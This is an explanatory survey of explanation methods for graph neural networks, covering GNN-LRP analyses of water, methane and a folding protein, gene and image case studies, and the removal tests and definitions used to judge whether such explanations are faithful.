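Simulating every atom in a fluid or a protein is slow, so researchers often replace groups of atoms with single particles called beads. Such a coarse-grained model needs an energy function for the beads. Traditional functions mostly add up a term for each pair of beads, but this may not be enough, because the function also has to account for the atoms that were replaced. The energy of two beads can then depend on the position of a third. A GNN can learn these many-body effects, but it returns only a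 total energy and the resulting forces.

Bonneau and colleagues used GNN-LRP to divide this total among pairs and triplets. They represented each methane molecule by a bead at its carbon atom and each water molecule by a bead at its oxygen atom. For each fluid they trained two networks, PaiNN and SO3Net, to reproduce forces from simulations of all the atoms. SO3Net represents directions in space in more detail than PaiNN.

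In the preprint of the study, *Peering inside the black box* by Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024), both networks have three rounds of message passing, so each walk lists four beads, with repeats allowed. The relevance of the walks then combines as follows:

- The two-body relevance of beads i and j is the sum over all walks that visit both of them and no other bead, such as i–i–j–i. There are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such walks.
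- The three-body relevance of i, j and k is the sum over all walks that visit all three and no other bead, such as i–j–k–i. There are 36 if all three beads are neighbours of one another.

The output is an energy, so negative relevance means that an interaction stabilizes the fluid and positive relevance means that the interaction destabilizes it. The scores are not in units of energy.

All four models learned the strong repulsion at very short distances that keeps beads from overlapping. In the water models, two-body relevance was most negative at about 3 ångströms, roughly the distance between neighbouring molecules in the liquid. Relevance also fell to zero at long range, but this would happen whatever the networks learned, because their design forces interactions to vanish at a cutoff distance. Among the methane models, PaiNN showed a slight stabilizing dip near the most common distance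 between neighbours, while SO3Net showed hardly any because its cutoff was shorter.

The fluids differed most clearly in three-body relevance, which was close to zero for methane but substantial for water. PaiNN and SO3Net produced similar maps of it. Water molecules form hydrogen bonds in preferred directions, which a sum over pairs can't capture well, whereas methane molecules attract one another weakly and about equally in every direction.

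Water's three-body terms seem to have two roles. Bonneau and colleagues separated walks that stay at a bead for one step, such as i–i–j–k, from walks that move at every step. The walks with a stay were mostly destabilizing and depended mainly on distance, so the researchers think they correct two-body terms that would otherwise make the fluid too ordered. The other walks were stabilizing and favoured angles of 50 to 60 degrees, which match molecules in the gaps of water's roughly tetrahedral arrangement.

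The journal version repeats the range of 50 to 60 degrees but describes each triplet by the largest angle of its triangle, which can't be less than 60. With that definition, the range only makes sense for triangles that are nearly equilateral.

### What confirmed the reading of the fluids

The agreement between PaiNN and SO3Net is some evidence that the pattern comes from the fluids and not from one architecture. But both networks learned from the same simulations, and the same explanation method produced both sets of scores, so a bias in the simulations or the method could have affected both sets.

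A better test, which doesn't depend on LRP or a neural network, used a model with no three-body terms. Bonneau and colleagues built it with inverse Monte Carlo, which adjusts the forces between pairs until a simulation reproduces the distances seen in the reference fluid. The model also reproduced the angles between neighbouring molecules for methane but not for water, as the relevance scores implied. SchNet, whose features lack the directional information of the other two networks, likewise did well on methane but could not fully reproduce water.

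Bonneau and colleagues also compared GNN-LRP with the traditional way of finding many-body terms, which runs the network on isolated groups of beads. The two-body term is the energy of an isolated pair minus the energies of its two beads alone, and the three-body term is the energy a triplet adds beyond its pairs. This method also indicated that water needs many-body terms, but its scores were noisy and didn't reveal the similarity between the two architectures. They attribute the noise to the missing surroundings, since an isolated pair of water beads is unlike anything in a liquid.

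GNN-LRP uses the activations from the full graph, so its "two-body" scores depend on each pair's surroundings. The same pair at the same distance can receive different scores in different parts of the fluid, which is impossible for a true pair potential. *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) says it is still largely unexplained how such models divide energy among interactions of different sizes. The walk scores give one such division, which was accurate enough to predict that a pair-only model would fail for water, but they don't settle the general question.

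The explanations also revealed a flaw in PaiNN's methane model that ordinary tests had missed. Some triplets with two beads only 3.15 ångströms apart had stabilizing three-body relevance, although repulsion should dominate at that distance. SO3Net had no such terms. The simulations looked normal, probably because these arrangements are rare and the two-body repulsion is about ten times as strong. Bonneau and colleagues suggest that better training data would remove the flaw. If retraining did remove it, that would also confirm that the scores had identified a real error.

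### The folding of a small protein

Bonneau and colleagues applied the method to NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids. They represented each amino acid as one bead and trained PaiNN on about 2.4 million snapshots from all-atom simulations. Fixed formulas for bonds, angles and close-range repulsion supply part of the model's energy, and the network supplies the rest. The walk scores explain only the network's part.

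When NTL9 folds, it forms three strands that lie side by side and a helix that packs against them. In folded structures, the stabilizing pairs were mostly contacts within these elements, with the strongest between strands 1 and 3. In unfolded structures, stabilizing and destabilizing pairs also appeared elsewhere. The strongest three-body terms stabilized the helix and the overall shape.

One contact between strands 1 and 3, joining a water-avoiding valine to a charged glutamate, was destabilizing. This pair is also repulsive in Martini 3, a widely used coarse-grained model with separately set parameters. The bead model contains no side chains, the parts of amino acids that cause this repulsion, so the network must have learned their effect from the forces.

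NTL9 can fold along two routes, and Bonneau and colleagues compared an intermediate state from each with the folded state. In one intermediate, the relevance scores suggested that the helix and the pairing of strands 1 and 3 were in place, but that strands 1 and 2 were not yet properly joined. The structures confirmed that strands 1 and 2 had paired incorrectly. In the other intermediate, only strands 1 and 2 had joined correctly. The scores showed which interactions the model used to distinguish the states, and contained more detail than a map of which amino acids touch. They revealed no new pathway, since earlier simulations by other researchers had found the same two routes.

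Finally, Bonneau and colleagues changed single amino acids in the model's input and recalculated the relevance:

- Replacing isoleucine 4 with asparagine, which is about the same size but attracts water, destabilized its contacts with water-avoiding amino acids in the neighbouring strands.
- Replacing leucine 30 with the larger phenylalanine destabilized the whole helix. It also weakened contacts between strands 1 and 3 that didn't involve the changed amino acid, which a model made only of independent pair terms could not have shown.

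Laboratory experiments on NTL9 had already found that both positions help stabilize the folded protein, and that even small changes in side-chain size at position 30 are harmful. The model had learned from only one version of the protein, so its response to the changes is more impressive than a match on the original sequence. But the evidence for destabilization is again a change in relevance. A fuller test would simulate the altered proteins with the coarse-grained model and compare their loss of stability with the laboratory measurements.

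### Genes in a breast cancer network

Biological cases are harder because the right explanation is often unknown. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) used LRP-ε and three other methods to score single genes, rather than walks, in a GNN that distinguishes breast tumours from normal tissue. In the input graph, nodes are proteins, edges are known associations between them, and each node's feature is the activity of the corresponding gene. The data came from 1,222 tissue samples, only 113 of them normal, and the GNN's balanced accuracy was 89.7%.

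Higgins and colleagues first tested the methods on small artificial graphs with a planted signal. When the signal was spread over several connected nodes, LRP placed 72% to 92% of its relevance on the right ones, almost the same as Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients and GNNExplainer did worse. In a separate comparison of propagation rules on these graphs, LRP-γ placed 88% to 98% of its relevance on the right nodes, while z⁺ placed only 56% to 59% there. This fits the earlier evidence against z⁺, and the network here had only three graph layers.

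The tumour analysis covered four genes with well-known roles in breast cancer, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, together with their direct neighbours in the network. The enrichment ratio is the average score inside a gene's neighbourhood divided by the average outside it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen gene from inside the neighbourhood scores higher than one from outside, so 0.5 is chance level.

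| Method | Enrichment ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| Plain gradient | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| LRP-ε | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

Higgins and colleagues describe LRP's enrichment as ranging from 1.6 to 2.9, but their detailed results give 0.64 for BRCA1, so its neighbourhood scored lower on average than the rest of the network. They also call LRP's AUC high, although it is below chance for all four genes. Enrichment and AUC can disagree because enrichment compares averages, which a few large scores can raise. If one of ten neighbours scores 50 and the others score 0, while every gene outside scores 1, the enrichment ratio is 5 but the AUC is 0.1. For LRP and Integrated Gradients, then, a few neighbours of the cancer genes scored very highly and most scored less than typical genes elsewhere.

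The paper's main finding is a pattern resembling the eye of a storm, in which a cancer gene has a low score, its direct neighbours have the highest scores, and scores then fall with distance. Integrated Gradients fits this pattern well. LRP fits it less well, because around BRCA1 the average score was 0.0010 for direct neighbours and 0.0028 for genes two steps away.

The low scores at the centre may also have a simpler explanation. Integrated Gradients gave all four cancer genes a score of exactly 0, while the plain gradient gave ESR1 and TP53 high scores. Methods that multiply by the input always give 0 to a feature whose value is 0, so missing activity data for these genes could produce the same pattern. Researchers would need to rule this out before giving the zeros a biological meaning.

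Higgins and colleagues then turned the pattern into a score for finding other important genes, and combined the methods' rankings. The combined ranking placed TP53 fifth among all the proteins, but they had derived the pattern from the same four genes they used to judge the ranking's success. When they tuned the methods' weights, LRP's weight fell to zero. The hundred genes with the highest LRP-based scores were associated mainly with processing drugs and other foreign chemicals, not with familiar cancer pathways. Higgins and colleagues treat their candidate genes as hypotheses and call for independent biological validation, which seems right given how weak and inconsistent the evidence from LRP is.

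### Edges, parts and objects in images

An image classifier can also be treated as a GNN that works on a lattice of image positions. Schnake and colleagues did this with VGG-16, whose convolutional layers form five blocks. The network has too many layers to list complete walks, so they recorded only where each walk entered and left a block. They handled several walks in each pass, which let them finish a block in about 49 backward passes. They drew the result as arrows, each running from an entry position to the average exit position, weighted by relevance.

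For a photograph of a teapot, the arrows in block 3 followed local edges. In block 4 they converged on the centres of parts such as the handle, the spout and the knob on the lid. In block 5 they converged on the middle of the teapot, which suggests that the network was combining the parts into a whole.

The second photograph showed an arm holding a dumbbell. Researchers at Google had reported in 2015 that images generated from a network's representation of a dumbbell tended to include an arm, so people already suspected that classifiers used the arm as a cue. In VGG-16, blocks 3 and 4 processed the arm and the weight separately. In block 5, the arrows from both met near the wrist, and Schnake and colleagues concluded that the network had joined them into a single "dumbbell-arm" concept.

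A heatmap of this photograph could show that both the arm and the weight had positive relevance, but not whether the network added up separate evidence for each or combined them into a single feature. The difference matters for predicting errors, because a network that only adds evidence might recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor with somewhat less confidence, while one that depends on the combination might not recognise it at all.

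The arrows support the second possibility but don't establish it. Each arrow points to an average, so a position that sends half its relevance three steps to the left and half three steps to the right gets an arrow of length zero, although no relevance stayed there. Arrows can therefore meet at a point that few individual walks reach. Even walks that end at the same position might feed different neurons there, in which case the network has brought the arm and the weight to the same place without combining them. Schnake and colleagues also chose only two photographs, as illustrations, so the results don't show how often VGG-16 works this way.

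### Which readings researchers tested

The claim that water needs three-body terms has the best support, because Bonneau and colleagues built a model without them and it failed where the relevance scores indicated it would. For the protein, they inspected the structures of one intermediate state and changed the sequence to see how the model responded. The laboratory results on mutations already existed, but the network was not trained on them.

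Only existing chemistry supports the interpretations involving bond order, dipoles and the NO₂ group. Agreement with chemistry makes the explanations plausible, but it is weak evidence that each walk has the right score, because an accurate model of molecular energy would have to account for bond strength in some way. Removal tests on several of the same networks provide separate evidence about the scores, but not about the interpretations people gave them.

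The unexpected readings would be easier to test than the expected ones. Someone could replace "Hugh Grant" with another name and see whether the predicted sentiment falls, or cover the arm and then the weight in the photograph and compare how much each lowers the prediction score. Each test needs only a few more runs of the network, but Schnake and colleagues based both readings on relevance alone.

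## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the input

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model produced its prediction, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what people expect to matter. If the sentiment network that Schnake and colleagues trained treats "Hugh Grant" as evidence of a positive review, a faithful explanation must give the name positive relevance, even if that looks odd. An explanation that gave relevance only to the adjectives would be more plausible but less faithful.

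Plausibility tests need a known answer, which real data often lacks. Most researchers therefore test faithfulness, usually by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Checking that relevance is conserved can't replace a removal test. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers check whether the scores add up to the output, but any method that conserves relevance by design passes automatically. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes a similar point about attribution graphs for an image generator. A graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict what happens in the original model, so the paper compares the graph's predictions with the effects of switching off single features in that model.

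### Pixel flipping and node flipping

Pixel flipping removes an image's pixels in order of relevance and records the output after each step. Removing the most relevant pixels first should change the output quickly, and removing the least relevant first should hardly change it. Schnake and colleagues adapted this to graphs as node flipping, with two tasks:

- **Activation:** start with an empty graph and add nodes so that the output rises as far and as fast as possible. At each step, the next node is the one that gives the enlarged subgraph the most relevance.
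- **Pruning:** start with the full graph and remove nodes so that the output changes as little as possible. At each step, the next node is the one whose removal keeps the subgraph's relevance closest to that of the full graph.

The score for each task is the area under the curve, calculated here as the average of the recorded values. Higher is better for activation, which records the output, while lower is better for pruning, which records how much the output changes from the original.

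In the three-node chain A–B–C, whose output was 15, the node scores were 5, 0 and 10. The walk scores gave relevances such as 8 for {B, C} and 3 for {A, C}. The two kinds of score lead to different orders:

| Task and scores used | Order of nodes | Recorded values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, node scores | C, A, B | 2, 3, 15 | 6.67 |
| Activation, walk scores | C, B, A | 2, 8, 15 | 8.33 |
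| Pruning, node scores | B, A, C | 12, 13, 15 | 13.33 |
| Pruning, walk scores | A, B, C | 7, 13, 15 | 11.67 |

Node scores do worse because they treat B as dispensable, although it is the only connection between A and C.

Choosing one node at a time can still miss nodes that matter only together. Schnake and colleagues point out that this may understate the quality of walk scores and suggest choosing some nodes by their individual scores to reduce the problem.

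### The GNN-LRP benchmark

Schnake and colleagues ran both tasks on seven prediction problems. Each table cell gives the activation score, then the pruning score. The SchNet energy figures are on a different scale from the others.

| Network | Node-level LRP | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, GCN | 2.29, 2.55 | 2.72, 1.93 | 2.65, 2.10 | 0.75, 3.39 |
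| Synthetic graphs, GIN | 3.60, 3.20 | 3.92, 2.85 | 3.81, 3.05 | 1.39, 4.89 |
| Synthetic graphs, spectral | 1.39, 2.78 | 2.29, 2.22 | 1.30, 2.61 | 0.04, 3.77 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 19.58, 21.16 | 20.05, 20.12 | 20.23, 20.37 | 15.27, 22.89 |
| SchNet, energy | 10.39, 5.44 | 10.47, 5.39 | 10.41, 5.43 | 8.00, 7.97 |
| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.87, 0.40 | 1.09, 0.26 | 1.01, 0.28 | 0.38, 0.61 |
| VGG-16, images | 13.18, 6.67 | 14.04, 6.05 | not tested | 7.90, 11.47 |

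GNN-LRP had the best score in 13 of the 14 comparisons, although on SchNet it coincides with GNN-GI. The exception was sentiment activation, where GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges, scored best. Schnake and colleagues' description of GNN-LRP as "systematically the best method" in the benchmark is therefore a little too strong. Several other margins are small. In the activation task, GNNExplainer achieved about 98% of GNN-LRP's improvement over a random order on SchNet's energy and about 96% on the synthetic GIN. The results are averages without error margins, so it is hard to tell whether differences this small would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

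The advantage over node-level LRP is larger and more consistent, as one would expect from the chain. On VGG-16, however, GNN-GI had an activation score of only 12.03, below the 13.18 of node-level LRP, even though GNN-GI also scores walks. In this deep network, using LRP-γ instead of gradients seems to have mattered more than following walks.

### Fidelity, comprehensiveness and deletion

Mask explainers return a subgraph instead of a ranking, so researchers usually test them with a pair of scores. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define the pair as follows, where p is the probability of the class:

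- Fidelity+ = p(full graph) − p(graph without the explanation). Higher is better.
- Fidelity− = p(full graph) − p(explanation alone). Lower is better.

Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. If removing the part of the molecule identified by the explanation lowers the probability to 0.30, and keeping only that part gives 0.85, fidelity+ is 0.60 and fidelity− is 0.05.

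Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text, are the same two differences computed with words instead of edges. Confusingly, a lower sufficiency score is better.

Papers define fidelity differently. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) takes the absolute value of each difference. If the explanation alone raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.98, the signed fidelity− is −0.08, which looks better than a perfect match, while the absolute version is 0.08 and counts as an error. Some versions use accuracy instead of probability. Researchers can also remove an edge by deleting it ("hard" removal) or by setting its weight to zero ("soft" removal). In *GInX-Eval*, the three top-ranked explainers differed between hard and soft removal on five of six datasets.

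Fidelity also doesn't account for the size of the explanation. As Zheng and colleagues point out, an explainer that returns the whole graph gets the best possible scores. Comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

Deletion and insertion scores avoid this by following the whole ranking. Deletion removes the most relevant parts first and measures the area under the output curve, so lower is better. Insertion adds the most relevant parts first to an empty or blurred input, so higher is better. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP with another common score, the area between two deletion curves, where one curve removes the most relevant parts first and the other removes the least relevant first (larger is better). *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) used this score for image transformers, setting 196 patches to zero one by one. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.269,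 LRP 0.340, AGCAM 0.369 and BiCAM, the paper's own method, 0.382. LRP beat rollout, as in earlier tests, but not AGCAM or BiCAM.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that a damaged input may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The output might then change because the input is strange, even if the removed part was unimportant. Zheng and colleagues give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules in which the expected explanation for mutagenicity is an NO₂ group with just two edges. Computing Fidelity− means running the network on this fragment, although it was trained only on whole molecules.

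Amara and colleagues found evidence that this matters. In a GNN trained on MUTAG, the internal representations of fragments from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and the network classified the fragments as non-toxic. They also used artificial graphs whose class depends only on whether they contain a house-shaped or a grid-shaped pattern. Accuracy fell when they removed edges outside the pattern, even though those edges don't affect the class.

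Their fidelity− rankings were sometimes absurd as well. A random explanation scored best on one dataset, and an explanation that ranked the expected edges last scored best on another. Strange inputs might be the cause, but the networks might also have ignored the expected edges, and fidelity alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

In a GNN, removing one edge also changes the features that nearby nodes receive. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that first select a subgraph and then predict from it. When they fed the selected subgraph back in, the same network scored some edges differently, mainly edges that didn't matter for the class.

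Insertion has a related weakness, because a partly restored image can score highly for the class through internal features that did not contribute to the original prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore tests whether the insertion score still depends on the original features and uses a black image to check whether evidence for the class can appear without any image content.

Removing nodes in a random order also damages the input, so damage alone is unlikely to explain most of GNN-LRP's lead over the random order. Damage could more easily explain small differences between explainers. One method may tend to keep connected groups of nodes while another leaves scattered ones, and the scattered nodes may be less like the graphs the network was trained on. Subtracting one deletion curve from another does not fully correct for this, because it removes only the damage that both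 orders cause equally.

### Retraining the network

One reply is to train the network on the reduced inputs. In 2018, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this for image classifiers in a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes from every image the features that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy falls.

Amara and colleagues adapted the idea to GNNs. They removed between 10% and 90% of the edges, fine-tuned the trained network on the reduced graphs at each level, and measured its accuracy on reduced test graphs. With fine-tuning, removing irrelevant edges from the graphs with houses and grids no longer lowered accuracy, while removing the pattern's edges lowered it sharply.

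Amara and colleagues then applied the test to other datasets. They didn't test LRP, but they concluded that Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, PGExplainer and several other methods were no better than random. On every dataset except one, though, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the expected explanation, which they attribute to correlations between edges. Where that happens, the test is weak evidence that an explainer is no better than random.

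Retraining also changes what the test measures, from how much the original network relied on the removed edges to how much information those edges add to the remaining data. The two can differ. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful explanation gives that edge all the relevance, but after its removal the retrained network can learn to use the second. Accuracy then stays the same, and the test gives the faithful explanation a poor score.

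*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* trains a new GNN to concentrate on the nodes that an explainer selects, then measures how much better it does than an ordinary GNN on graphs that differ from the training data. The experiments covered 11,200 models. The paper argues that fidelity can be high even when an explanation identifies an accidental correlation, whereas the real causes of a label should still predict it in new conditions. The test therefore measures whether an explanation found those causes, which is different from whether it is faithful to the original network. If that network relied on an accidental correlation, a faithful explanation should do badly.

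### Removing less, or replacing instead

Another approach is to keep the input realistic. Activation patching, for example, takes its replacement from a second ordinary sentence, such as one where Tom and Anna swap roles. This is harder with graphs, because deleting a bond from a molecule seldom produces another molecule in the dataset. Artificial data can avoid this problem. *Quantifying Explanation Quality* includes a dataset in which half the graphs contain triangles and the other half were made by removing one edge from every triangle. A removal test that breaks a triangle would then give a network trained on both halves an input similar to its training data. The result of any replacement still depends on what the researcher chose to put in.

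Zheng and colleagues keep graphs realistic by removing fewer edges. Their robust version of fidelity+ removes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 10% and averages over 50 random draws. Their version of fidelity− keeps the whole explanation and removes each edge outside it with a probability of 10%.

One test of the scores used datasets where a known pattern determines the class. It started from the correct pattern and created worse and worse explanations by deleting some of the pattern's edges and adding others. A good fidelity+ score should fall steadily as the explanation moves away from the pattern, giving a rank correlation of −1 with the number of wrong edges.

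| Dataset | GCN, ordinary fidelity+ | GCN, robust version | GIN, ordinary fidelity+ | GIN, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The improvement is large, but for the GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores ranked the explanations in the exact reverse of the expected order. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalizes poorly. The network may also not have used the grid pattern, in which case explanations closer to the pattern would be less faithful and the scores could be right. The experiment measures agreement with a pattern that people consider correct, so it tests faithfulness only if the network learned that pattern.

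Removing less also weakens the signal. If an explanation has two edges, as in MUTAG, a 10% chance of removing each leaves the graph unchanged in 81% of draws (0.9 × 0.9). The average over draws can still be used to rank explanations, but its size is a poor measure of how much the prediction depends on the whole NO₂ group.

### Training on masked inputs

If the network meets incomplete inputs during its original training, a removal test doesn't have to retrain it or avoid large changes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. In each training example, the share of masked tokens can lie anywhere between none and all. Replacing a token with the mask later therefore gives the model a kind of input it knows. The attribution for token i is the resulting fall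 in the output score ℓ:

α_i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to predict the effect of an intervention within a set tolerance (agreement). They also require the intervention to be of a kind the model was trained on (validity). They argue that common removal tests fail the validity requirement because most models were not trained on inputs containing zero vectors or random tokens. Earlier work added masking during fine-tuning, and Steerling-8B extends it to pretraining.

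For single tokens, agreement is automatic because the attribution is the measured effect, but it isn't guaranteed for groups. If a sentence states the same fact twice, masking either statement may change nothing while masking both changes the answer. The individual scores would then predict no effect from masking both. Masking a word also differs from deleting it, because this model still receives a signal that a token is there but unknown.

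Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests the approach is practical for new models, but it doesn't help explain models that weren't trained on masked inputs.

### Choosing rules by the test they have to pass

Outperforming other methods on a removal test is weaker evidence for LRP if researchers used the same test to choose its rules. Schnake and colleagues used values of γ as different as 0.5 and 3 in different networks and don't explain how they chose them, so readers can't tell whether this kind of selection affected the GNN-LRP benchmark.

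*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) openly describes the selection. It explains two kinds of network pretrained on the gene activity of individual cells. Cell2Sentence is a language model that reads a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active first, while scGPT reads each gene together with its activity. The researchers trained simple classifiers on top of these models to recognise cell types, then scored genes by their contribution to each classification.

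They first used the area between two deletion curves to choose LRP over other methods, and then used the same measure to choose the LRP rules for each model:

| Method | scGPT, blood cells | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 4.948 | 1.198 | 1.085 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 5.140 | 1.283 | 0.945 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.576 | 1.160 | 0.068 |
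| Attention rollout | 0.885 | 0.017 | −0.002 |
| Gradient × input | 0.268 | −0.600 | −0.121 |
| Random order | −0.008 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues set aside validation data for choosing the classifiers, but they report no separate cells for choosing the LRP rules. Even with the worse of the two attention rules, LRP beat every other method on all three models, so the choice between them can't explain its overall win. The choice does affect the margin. On Pythia-410M, LRP leads Integrated Gradients by 0.038 with the worse rule and by 0.123 with the better one. The models also differ in which other LRP rules they use, so the two rows may not show the full effect of tuning. Integrated Gradients also has settings to choose, such as the reference input, and the study doesn't report tuning them.

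The same study tested a second model more carefully. This model predicts how altering one gene affects the others, and its data were artificial, with 128 genes whose regulatory links the researchers had set. The study ranked genes using relevance from independent sets of cells, and masking the most relevant genes first still changed the predictions more than masking the least relevant first. Switching the attention rule hardly changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of computing gene relevance, so there was little to gain from choosing one rule over the other. Removing the input that identifies the altered gene reduced the correlation between predicted and true responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance of this input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the size of the changes in output.

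Using separate cells protects against picking a rule that scores best on one sample by chance, but not against a bias in the test itself. A rule that benefits from the way masking damages the input will benefit on new cells too. The check on the altered-gene input helps a little because it removes a different kind of input, but it is still a removal test, so it could have the same bias.

Some of the study's conclusions also go beyond what the tests covered. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used walks to examine marker genes that two similar types of blood cell share. Walks that stayed among these genes had almost no relevance, while all the walks that touched them, taken together, had much more. This suggests that the genes distinguish the cell types mainly in combination with others. The removal tests ranked single genes, so they support the gene scores but don't test this claim about combinations.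 Masking the other genes and checking whether the shared markers lose their effect would test it directly.

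## Conflicting definitions of faithfulness and tests with known answers

Two widely used removal scores can disagree about which explanation is more faithful, even for a model simple enough to understand completely. Suppose a model computes

s = 0.6·max(a, b) + 0.4·c

and all three inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Setting an input to 0 removes it. A good explanation has low sufficiency (the fall in output when only the explanation remains) and high comprehensiveness (the fall when we remove it).

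| Explanation | Output from it alone | Sufficiency | Output without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks {a} above {c}, but comprehensiveness ranks {c} above {a} because removing a doesn't lower the output while b is present. The two measures still disagree when an explanation can include two inputs. Sufficiency then ranks {a, c} above {a, b}, and comprehensiveness does the reverse.

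A third score, infidelity, checks whether an attribution predicts how much the output falls when we remove inputs. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.4, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) is perfect. These values add up to only 0.4, but a method that conserves relevance has to distribute the whole output of 1, so it can't get a perfect result on this version of the test.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a four-input function and three explanations of its output. Each explanation ranks first on a different one of these scores. Adding an input never lowers the function's output, so the scores can disagree even when no input counts against the prediction.

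### How the choice of changes affects the score

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, study explanations that consist of a subgraph. They call the rest of the graph the complement and define three conditions:

- An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the complement changes the model's output.
- It is strictly necessary if every change to the explanation changes the output.
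- It is strictly faithful if it meets both conditions.

Practical metrics test only some of the possible changes and measure how much the output moves. The degree of sufficiency of an explanation R is

Suf(R) = E[d(p(G), p(G′))]

where G is the original graph, G′ is a random graph that keeps R but changes the complement, p is the model's prediction and d measures the difference between two predictions. Necessity has the same form, except that G′ keeps the complement and changes R. Existing metrics differ in d and in how they choose G′. Fidelity− and its robust version, for example, differ only in G′.

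In the formula above, {a, c} is perfectly sufficient if the only allowed change is to remove b. If the test may also raise b to 2, the output rises from 1 to 1.6 and {a, c} is no longer sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues prove more generally that if some graph contains the explanation but gets a completely different prediction, a metric computed only on that graph gives the explanation the worst possible score. A bank that certifies its own explanations could therefore mislead people by withholding the settings of its metric.

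Their experiments provide weaker evidence. They compared three modular GNNs, which select a subgraph and then predict from it, on artificial graphs that join a small pattern to a larger base. The table gives sufficiency scores out of 100, rescaled so higher is better, with their spread over five runs.

| Graphs and allowed changes | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bases, swap complements and delete edges | 81 ± 3 | 78 ± 1 | 65 ± 7 |
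| Familiar bases, delete edges only | 82 ± 3 | 84 ± 2 | 73 ± 6 |
| New bases, swap complements and delete edges | 83 ± 6 | 76 ± 2 | 85 ± 9 |
| New bases, delete edges only | 88 ± 6 | 79 ± 3 | 86 ± 3 |

Changing the type of alteration changes which model ranks first on both kinds of base, but the differences are within the spread. CIGA's rise from last place to first is larger, but the set of graphs to explain also changed, so the metric may not be the cause. The ranking on graphs of handwritten digits stayed the same throughout.

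Azzolin and colleagues make a stronger case against common necessity metrics, which don't penalize irrelevant edges. Suppose a one-layer GNN classifies the node at the end of a long line of nodes, so only the edge to its immediate neighbour matters. An explanation with just this edge gets the same fidelity+ as one with the whole line, because deleting either disconnects the node. Robust fidelity+ has the same fault because it deletes each edge in the explanation with a fixed probability, however many there are.

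They address this by deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation. Deleting one edge at random has a 1/2 chance of removing the edge that matters if the explanation has two edges, and a 1/10 chance if it has ten. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21, while their own score fell from 54 to 34.

### When the only perfect explanation is the whole graph

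An injective GNN gives different outputs for different graphs. This is a desirable property, because a network that gives two graphs the same output can't put them in different classes. But Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an injective GNN classifies whole graphs, its only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose an explanation leaves out an edge. Deleting that edge produces a different graph, so the output changes, if only slightly.
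2. A change to the complement has therefore changed the output, so the explanation isn't strictly sufficient.
3. The whole graph has no complement to change, so it is strictly sufficient. It is also strictly necessary, because any deletion changes the output.

If a GNN with L layers classifies single nodes, the same argument gives an explanation that contains everything within L steps of the node being classified. In both cases, the explanation is uninformative because it doesn't depend on the weights the network has learned.

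The three-node chain from earlier behaves this way, since removing any edge lowers its output of 15. The formula with max(a, b) has the opposite problem, because it has no strictly faithful explanation. The set {a, c} is sufficient when the test only removes inputs, but it isn't necessary, since removing a doesn't change the output. Adding b to the set doesn't help, because removing a alone still has no effect.

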